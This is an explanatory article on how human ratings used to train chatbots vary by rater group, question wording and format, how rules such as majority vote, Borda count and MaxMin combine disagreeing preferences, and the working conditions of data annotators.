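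| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

These seven differences come from 70 comparisons, and each has a p-value of 0.01 or lower. Chance would produce about one such result, so most are probably real. But politics and ethnicity made no clear difference to ratings of toxicity, the quality closest to harm. Germans and Americans did not clearly differ on anything. Some differences could still cancel out in an average over 1,761 answers. For example, the opposite reactions to anti-Black language and African American English would do so if a study mixed the two.

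### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues came close to the ideal experiment, in which only the raters change. They trained separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair. But each person saw only five answers, so the two groups did not rate exactly the same ones.

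OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as yes or no. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each of these two gaps in emotional awareness means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. All these effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small.

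Conservatives and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps generous raters let through answers that stricter raters would have marked down, so the model had less to learn from their ratings. GPT-4o-mini's scoring may also be closer to that of liberal and White raters, in which case models trained on those groups' ratings would score higher even if every model suited its own raters equally well. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this does not show whose standard it was applying. A better test would be to have members of each group rate both models.

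### How the researchers recorded and combined the ratings

In two further experiments, Ali and colleagues no longer grouped the raters and varied only how they used the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the same models before training.

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five options | −0.242 |
| All ratings, merged into three options | −0.225 |
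| All ratings, merged into two options, without "neutral" | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the two-point scale. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because the two-point version left out every neutral rating. The researchers also made the shorter scales by merging five-point answers, and people given only two options might answer differently.

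Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The results support a more modest conclusion, because averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also hides disagreement by combining the ratings into one.

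Majority voting was also at a disadvantage. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke these ties at random. Three people choosing at random would all pick different options 48% of the time. This may be why majority voting did little better than using one rater. The version that required full agreement was trained on only around 260 answers. Using all the ratings clearly helped, but it is less clear that it helped because minority views survived, since a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a minority had more influence on the model.

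These choices still mattered more than the raters' sex. Switching from a majority vote to using all ratings changed the toxicity score by 0.084, more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

The training algorithm made an even larger difference. In the last experiment, which used ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers at a time and rewards those that score above the group's average. With the same ratings, it reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029.

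Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on emotional awareness ratings raised it by 0.083. The two gains were not clearly different. The models seem to have learned to give nicer answers in general more than they learned the particular quality people had rated.

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to commercial chatbots. The prompts were all about gender, the models were small and lacked the usual safety training, and the researchers measured only two outcomes. A chatbot that already avoids insults has much less toxicity to reduce. Conservatives made up only 19% of the participants, and the researchers acknowledge that older people were also underrepresented.

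### Do demographic labels stand in for values?

A company might hope to represent women's views of harm by hiring some women. This works well only if women largely agree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity inside each group with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and randomly shuffled ratings give about 0. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. So even within these groups, people disagreed 56% to 67% as much as expected by chance.

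The difference between the sexes is small by comparison. Ordinal regression models ratings as categories on an underlying continuous scale, and on that scale the gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings is about a ninth of the residual standard deviation. If a random woman and a random man rated the same answer, the woman would find it more toxic roughly 53% of the time. Ali and colleagues write that demographic groups "differ fundamentally" in how they evaluate harm, which is hard to reconcile with that much overlap.

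Which group appears to agree most can also depend on how agreement is measured. In the DICES data, Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular response.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested demographic and psychological characteristics together by having 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). The raters also reported their age, sex, politics and other personal details, and answered questionnaires on values, moral judgement and empathy. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

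All these traits together explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27%. As Li and colleagues point out, this comparison understates the influence of traits a little. The prompts ranged from harmless to extreme, so much of the variation had nothing to do with who was rating, and traits would explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters. Even so, most of the differences between people remained unexplained, although the questionnaire was far longer than one a company is likely to give its raters. Similarly, Verhoeven and colleagues found that raters' characteristics helped only modestly to predict a reward model's errors in PRISM.

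Demographic labels are therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they think. Recruiting from different groups can still matter, because a small average difference can decide a close vote. If 52% of women consider an answer toxic, the odds from the regression imply that about 47% of men do, so a panel of women would tend to label it toxic and a panel of men would not.

### When one person gives two answers

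People in the same group may disagree because they have different values, but some may have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have spent years on how to combine raters' preferences but have hardly asked whether the ratings reflect preferences.

The concern comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. People give them when they have no real opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality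 rate", though the two mean the same thing.

People can also understand the same question differently, which leads to what Coyne calls fragmentation. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each:

- **Non-attitudes** contain no information about values, so developers should exclude them or give them less weight.
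- **Constructed preferences** contain some information but may change with the wording, so developers should improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from problems such as a rater misreading the task, so developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine preferences** are what developers want to train on, including those that conflict.

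To check whether a rater's answers reflect a genuine preference, a developer can show the rater the same item twice, reword it, change the order of the answers or ask related questions. A rater with a genuine preference should respond similarly each time. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting will also pass these checks, so detecting different interpretations requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

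The researchers applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they looked for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of these 136 pairs contained the same answer, and it isn't inconsistent to score different answers differently. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, but this figure seems to have the same problem.

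They then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In one of the artefacts, a rater gave both 47 and 1 to a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's question.

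This is weak evidence for non-attitudes on contested questions. All 25 cases labelled non-attitudes involved pleasantries or plain facts, and none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or tasks such as writing a story received the label. That is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers used the label where they could see no plausible basis for a preference. Only four of the 44 cases were about values, and people may score greetings carelessly and still have firm views on abortion. The cases also all came from ratings that had changed, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. For political questions, the argument still relies mostly on the older survey research.

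The second check, on wording, produced stronger evidence. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Raters' scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Scores differed most for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the first the maximum of 100 and the second 0.

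In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, such as one that described cruelty to a cat more graphically. In 8% of cases, raters scored the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points. Some of these raters may have had reasons the researchers didn't see. There were only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so many raters may have read the second, which asked about maximising power output, as a more ordinary engineering question.

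Random answers would weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose three in ten raters have no opinion and choose between two answers at random, while nine in ten of the rest prefer answer A. A then receives 78% of the votes, and the gap between the two answers' scores in the reward model falls from about 2.2 to 1.3. Ghafouri and colleagues make the more serious claim that inconsistent ratings lean in one direction rather than varying at random.

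### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The effects described in their appendix are smaller. The reported shift is the 13.19-point difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

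For the majority judgements, Li and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the two combined. Even 11% is probably more than a developer would see in ordinary data, because they chose mostly borderline prompts.

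The direction of the change matters more than its exact size. Raters who were more consistent saw more harm, so keeping only their ratings would make a chatbot more cautious, much as the screening test did in the diet example.

The measure is also a doubtful test of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and divided the variation in a person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A result below 1 counts as relatively consistent, and one above 1 as unstable. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices this will give them different scores.

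Suppose two people rate five privacy prompts, ranging from mild to serious, and five harmless prompts on another topic. A strict rater gives 90 to every privacy prompt and 10 to the rest. A lenient rater gives 90 only to the two most serious privacy prompts and 10 to everything else. Both follow a clear rule. The strict rater's privacy scores don't vary, so the inconsistency measure is 0. For the lenient rater it is about 1.7, which would count as less stable than random. This could explain at least part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) the researchers found between inconsistency and average harm ratings.

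One objection to filtering is that it may remove real minorities. Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so filtering would probably leave the mix of men and women or liberals and conservatives much the same. But it would remove a disproportionate number of lenient raters, and a company that checked only its raters' demographics would not notice.

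Filtering may also remove people who find a case hard. The rater who gave the Kanye West answer scores of 87 and 54 might have been torn between two reasonable ways to judge it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such ratings can be useful. If a rater prefers answer A in three settings out of four, a developer can treat this as a weak preference for A. Excluding everyone who wavers would leave only ratings from people who are sure, so the reward model's training data would make the question look easier than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters say they are unsure, without penalty.

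They also reply to the objection that the inconsistent raters were not paying attention. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and it varied with the wording and the type of content. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that using their checks to filter or reweight ratings produces a better reward model.

Some filtering is easier to defend. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 American raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave all 350 conversations the same label. The researchers had chosen a mixture of safe and unsafe conversations, so raters who gave them all the same label were probably careless, especially if they also finished very quickly. However, someone who believes that a chatbot's words can never do harm would also label every conversation the same way.

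### Rating one answer or comparing two

How a company asks for a judgement can also change the judgement. Developers prefer comparisons partly because they believe comparisons are more reliable than separate scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested that belief with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time, they compared the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or neither and saying how much better it was. Two students judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

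Direct comparisons were not clearly more reliable than separate scores. Two students comparing answers directly made the same choice 59% of the time, while preferences worked out from their separate scores matched 54% of the time. But on a measure that corrects for chance and accounts for the size of differences, agreement was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for separate scores.

The two formats often gave different results for the same person. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time, hardly more often than two students agreed in a direct comparison. The difference was somewhat larger after correcting for chance, at 0.50 against 0.40. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement among students in one format also did so in the other.

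Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, and that whether people disagree depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Both conclusions may be right, but the study can't rule out that the students' judgements were unstable. Nobody did the same task twice, so a student who changed their mind between formats might also have changed it if given the same format again. With only two raters per item, strong disagreement could also depend partly on who happened to rate it.

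Repeating some items in the same format would show how much of the change came from the format. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that each rater see at least 15 to 20 items again, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 cost of a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each.

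## What happens to disagreement when ratings are combined?

Better questions and repeated items can remove some careless ratings, but raters with settled views will still disagree. A company that trains one chatbot on all their rankings has to turn that disagreement into a single set of answers. Choosing the rule for doing this is a choice about values, because the rule can determine which answer wins.

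### How a modest majority becomes a fixed answer

Under the formula with β, training can amplify a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model gives the two equally often. The gap in scores is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 1 the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, matching the vote, but with β = 0.1 it gives A about 98% of the time. Even a 51–49 vote becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01.

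The reward model is accurate in all these cases, so better rating data would not help. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and show that the chatbot generally reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the base model starts out equally likely to give each answer. They call the extreme case, in which training virtually erases minority preferences, *preference collapse*.

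A lopsided base model can also outweigh the majority. If it gives B 99 times as often as A, a 60% vote for A with β = 1 only lowers B's share from 99% to about 98.5%. Xiao, Li and colleagues took random pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra word makes an exact text less likely. If so, the finding probably overstates how far a base model leans towards an opinion, because the model can express the same opinion in many wordings.

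### The same votes, two winners

Suppose raters rank three replies to a political question: a partisan one, a balanced one and a refusal. The partisan reply takes the side of 51% of the raters, who rank it first, the balanced reply second and the refusal last. The other 49% rank the balanced reply first, the refusal second and the partisan reply last.

| Reply | Votes against partisan | Votes against balanced | Votes against refusal | Contests won | Average share of votes |
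|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | – | 51% | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| Balanced | 49% | – | 100% | 1 | 74.5% |
| Refusal | 49% | 0% | – | 0 | 24.5% |

A company that goes by pairwise majorities will pick the partisan reply, which beats both of the others. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison will instead score the balanced reply highest. In the best fit, the balanced reply scores about 0.71 above the partisan reply, which scores about 0.80 above the refusal. The model predicts that 67% of raters prefer the balanced reply to the partisan one, but only 49% do. No three scores can match all three votes, so the fit matches each reply's total wins.

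This holds in general. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins against all the others add up to its actual wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The scores therefore rank the answers by their average share of the votes, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that reward models learn this ranking from raters who disagree, provided the model can give each answer any score and has unlimited data.

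Both rules are reasonable. Pairwise majority lets 51% of people decide the result. The Borda count also takes into account that nobody ranks the balanced reply last. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

A developer can switch from one rule to the other while cleaning its data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and discard the split before they train the reward model. This amounts to counting contests won, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and it would make the partisan reply the winner. (In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, majority voting also made the training less effective.)

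The result also depends on which replies are compared and how often. Without the refusal, the partisan reply would beat the balanced one 51–49. Once raters have compared the partisan reply with each of the others 100 times, just three comparisons of the balanced reply with the refusal are enough to put the balanced reply ahead. Including ten almost identical refusals instead of one would raise the balanced reply's average share to about 95% and leave the partisan reply's at 51%. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

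Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 51% pretended to prefer the refusal to the balanced reply, the balanced reply's average share would fall to 49% and the partisan reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive, though contractors working separately would find it hard to coordinate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give raters no reason to lie. Its main example is a rule that follows one rater chosen at random.

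### What votes leave out

Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not spend time reading about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the benefit to 80% of users by one point each and raises it for the other 20% by twenty points each. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but four out of five prefer the answer without it.

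Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always tell from such comparisons which answer has the highest average benefit, even with unlimited data. But they think it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, so they don't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit can be lost this way. Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case value of the best possible chatbot's average benefit divided by the trained chatbot's. They assume people choose more reliably when they care more. If someone values an answer d more than the alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1, they pick it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−k·d)), where k measures how reliably people choose.

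Suppose k = 5. Answer A gives 20% of people a benefit of 1 and the other 80% nothing, while answer B gives the 80% a benefit of 0.1 and the 20% nothing. The first group picks A 99% of the time. The second group has a weak preference and picks B 62% of the time. The votes split almost evenly, so the reward model scores A and B about the same, although A's average benefit is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below k/2, or about 2.5 in this case. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, RLHF has a worse guarantee when k is large, somewhere between roughly k and a multiple of k². With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially.

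The exponential result depends on an unusual situation in which raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer that the base model almost never gives. The scores then reflect how A and B do against that third answer, and the one with far less benefit can score higher. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which Haghtalab co-wrote, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the base model gives. When the comparisons come from the same model that training starts from, RLHF performs within a constant factor of the best possible method. Developers already prefer to collect rankings on answers from the model in training or its close relatives, so the extreme losses are probably rare.

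A high average is also only one possible aim. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds that a guarantee about the whole population doesn't protect any particular group within it.

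### Can a reward model overrule everyone?

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher. But a real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it relies on features that answers share, such as tone or length. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

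Their proof uses six answers in three pairs, with the two answers in each pair nearly identical. Raters disagree about the large differences between pairs, but they all prefer the same answer in the last pair. That answer has slightly less of one feature than its twin and more of another, by an even smaller amount. The model's weights depend mostly on the large differences, and the majority's choices there give the first feature a positive weight. The model therefore scores the answer everyone prefers below its twin.

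The same proof shows that these models can break a second condition, *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires a model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever it can. Ge and colleagues showed that training on majority votes alone can restore this condition, but any rule that uses only majority votes must sometimes go against a unanimous preference.

They propose another rule that meets both conditions. It scores each answer by how many other answers it beats in a majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that the model can place there without contradicting a unanimous vote. To use the rule, the developer has to know the majority's view on every pair and solve many small optimisation problems. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that breaks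 the two conditions less often than the standard method, but leaves open how to run it efficiently on large numbers of answers.

It is unclear how much these failures matter in practice. The unanimous preference in the proof concerns two almost identical answers, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF does follow majorities under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one of those assumptions is that a single rater judges each pair. That was true of most of InstructGPT's data. But a reward model also learns from similar answers to similar prompts, so it may in effect still be fitting conflicting judgments from different raters.

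### What Arrow's theorem does and does not show

Many papers on this subject cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published around 1950. It says that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two.
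- It doesn't simply copy one person's ranking.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why adding a refusal could change the order of the partisan and balanced replies. Pairwise majority meets the third condition but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank the replies partisan, balanced, refusal; another third balanced, refusal, partisan; and the rest refusal, partisan, balanced. Two thirds then prefer partisan to balanced, two thirds prefer balanced to refusal, and two thirds prefer refusal to partisan. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show that the winner under RLHF depends on which pairs are in the data. Cycles are less of a concern when opinions lie along a single scale, such as how large the police budget should be, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own position.

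Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly, because RLHF learns continuous scores from probabilistic choices. Gârbacea still concludes from the theorem that no way of combining preferences is free of values. That conclusion is right, though the 51–49 example supports it without the theorem.

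Fair aggregation may still be possible under Arrow's theorem, and some rules may be less arbitrary than others. A company may reasonably accept a rule that sometimes lets a third option affect the order of two others. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so a company that learned how much people care could use methods the theorem doesn't cover.

### Keeping the distribution of votes

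Several technical proposals try to preserve the disagreement. In preference matching, Xiao, Li and colleagues replace the penalty for diverging from the base model with a bonus for varied answers. In the ideal case, each answer's probability is then proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward score. If annotators split 60–40 between two answers, the chatbot gives those answers in the same ratio, regardless of how likely each was under the base model.

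Their first version made one small model write unnatural text. The text's perplexity, a measure that is lower for more natural text, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. This can happen because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and together they can take up a lot of the probability. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the base model. It reduced the measured mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

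Preference matching reproduces the reward model's scores, not the votes. For the three replies above, it would ideally give the balanced reply 58% of the time, the partisan reply 29% and the refusal 13%, although nobody ranked the refusal first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters or instructions conflict. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their predicted range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer still has to decide how to treat answers with a wide range of scores. Judging an answer by its worst scores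 comes close to giving objectors a veto, which makes sense for dangerous requests but could rule out any frank answer about abortion.

*Nash learning* looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote, without using scores. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend this approach over the Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, which means it has the best guarantee for average benefit. In the three-way cycle, it would give each reply a third of the time. But when one answer beats all the others, Nash learning always chooses it, so without a penalty it would give the partisan reply 100% of the time after a 51% vote, leaving the minority with nothing.

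A chatbot could instead give the partisan reply 51% of the time and the balanced one 49%. This would represent the raters accurately as a group, but about half of users, chosen at random, would get the partisan reply.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, sorts raters into groups by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the average score of the group it serves worst. In the 51–49 example it would probably favour the balanced reply, the only one that neither group ranks last.

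This protection can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose 95% of users score answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 5% score A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF picks B, because its lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0.4. Choosing B over A lowers the score by 0.4 for each person in the large group and raises it by 0.1 for each person in the small group.

The method also has to compare scores between groups, but annotators' choices between responses don't provide a basis for doing so. Adding ten to all of the worst-off group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but the group would no longer count as the worst off. A developer therefore has to choose a common scale, and that choice can determine which group the method protects. If the scale were based on people's direct ratings, a group that rated everything harshly would gain influence, as it could under maximum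 equal approval.

### Separate reward models for kinds of user

A developer can also keep several reward models instead of one. In the 51–49 example, two models weighted 51 to 49 would reproduce every vote, which no single Bradley–Terry model can do. The usual approach is to group raters by demographics or by their choices, but demographic labels predict people's judgements poorly. Halpern and others have proposed fitting a small set of reward models directly, so that their combined votes match the raters' split.

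An even vote may come from raters who don't care or from two opposed camps, and one comparison per person isn't enough to tell which. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions. If raters don't care, their two choices will be largely unrelated, whereas raters in opposed camps will tend to choose consistently. To use this method, the company would have to record which rater made which comparisons.

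It would also have to decide which reward model to apply to each user. The chatbot could ask users about their preferences, infer them from earlier conversations, or show several answers at once. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% from personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for tailoring text to individual users. That is good evidence for adapting style but little evidence for adapting answers to moral questions, where it is also debatable whether a chatbot should adapt to its user at all.

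### The case for averaging

Much disagreement among raters is error, which a company has no reason to preserve. Suppose 90% of raters choose the answer with the correct date of an election and 10% misread the question. A chatbot that matched the votes would give the wrong date one time in ten. Standard training with β = 0.1, starting from a base model evenly split between the two answers, would almost never give it. The same amplification that suppresses a minority view on abortion is useful here because it removes errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the noise is independent and similar for every answer, ordinary reward learning ranks answers by their true average benefit.

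A chatbot also needs a default answer for new users, because the company usually knows nothing about them. Even a system with several reward models needs a default until it learns more about the user. The Borda count tends to select a compromise, which may be quite a good default for politics. In the PARETO study, both conservatives and liberals gave balanced answers fairly high approval.

Gârbacea replies that an average may suit hardly anyone. If 60% of people prefer direct answers, the 40% who want caveats get a worse product, and they may also be in the minority on formality and length. With three independent questions that each split 60–40, only about 22% of users would be in the majority on all three. The argument is strong for style, which a chatbot can easily adapt to each user, but weaker for questions such as whether to help with a dangerous request, because the answer also affects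 other people.

A company could amplify the majority view on questions of fact and preserve disagreement on questions of value. But someone would first have to sort the prompts into these two groups, which again requires judging which questions are contested.

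## Who does the rating, how much of it, and under what conditions?

The rules for combining votes all treat a vote as a judgement someone made after reading the answers. How accurate that is depends partly on raters' working conditions. Few raters work directly for the company whose chatbot they judge. Developers mostly buy raters' time from vendors, firms that recruit and manage raters, and some vendors hire through staffing agencies.

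### Vendors, raters and experts

AWU-CWA, a union for Google's staff and contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. GlobalLogic, which is owned by Hitachi and supplies raters to Google, gets some of them from at least seven smaller firms. A person comparing two answers from Google's Gemini may therefore have two companies between them and Google.

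General raters compare answers, check facts and grade tone, much as InstructGPT's contractors did. As models have improved, developers have also hired experts to judge answers in fields such as law, medicine and programming. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier find coders, investment bankers and journalists for OpenAI, Meta and other companies. These workers can earn $150 an hour or more but have little job security.

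*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic's "super raters" do the same kind of work as its general raters, though they usually have a master's degree or doctorate. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees.

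Most data workers live in low-wage countries, according to the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries (Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025). They are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. The German development agency GIZ (2026) studied the workforce in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In Latin America, workers are most concentrated in Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Peru, according to Mushro's *From Double to Triple Burden* (2025). But these sources cover data work in general, including outlining pedestrians in photographs for self-driving cars. It is much harder to find out where the people who rank answers about abortion or policing live.

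Estimates of the size of the workforce differ widely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think that the developers of large models rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but acknowledge that there isn't enough public data for an exact figure. Shannon Wait, an organiser for the union, told Fraizer that Google alone may use as many as 12,000 AI workers. OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The consultancy Oxford Economics gave the highest figure in December 2025, when it found that data annotation had provided "earning opportunities" for nearly 200,000 people (Combs, *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*). These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the Oxford Economics figure may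 include people who labelled photographs for only one afternoon.

### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

One of the best-known reports about annotators covers people who labelled text rather than ranked answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, describes about three dozen people in Kenya who did this work for OpenAI from late 2021. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to build a tool that detects such text. It later added the tool to ChatGPT as a safety filter, and also used the work to remove toxic material from training data.

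The Kenyan workers sorted passages into categories rather than comparing chatbot answers, and their labels went into a filter rather than a reward model. The filter still affects what a chatbot treats as harmful, because someone has to decide what belongs in each category. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence when a character's consent became ambiguous. Perrigo found no reply in the documents.

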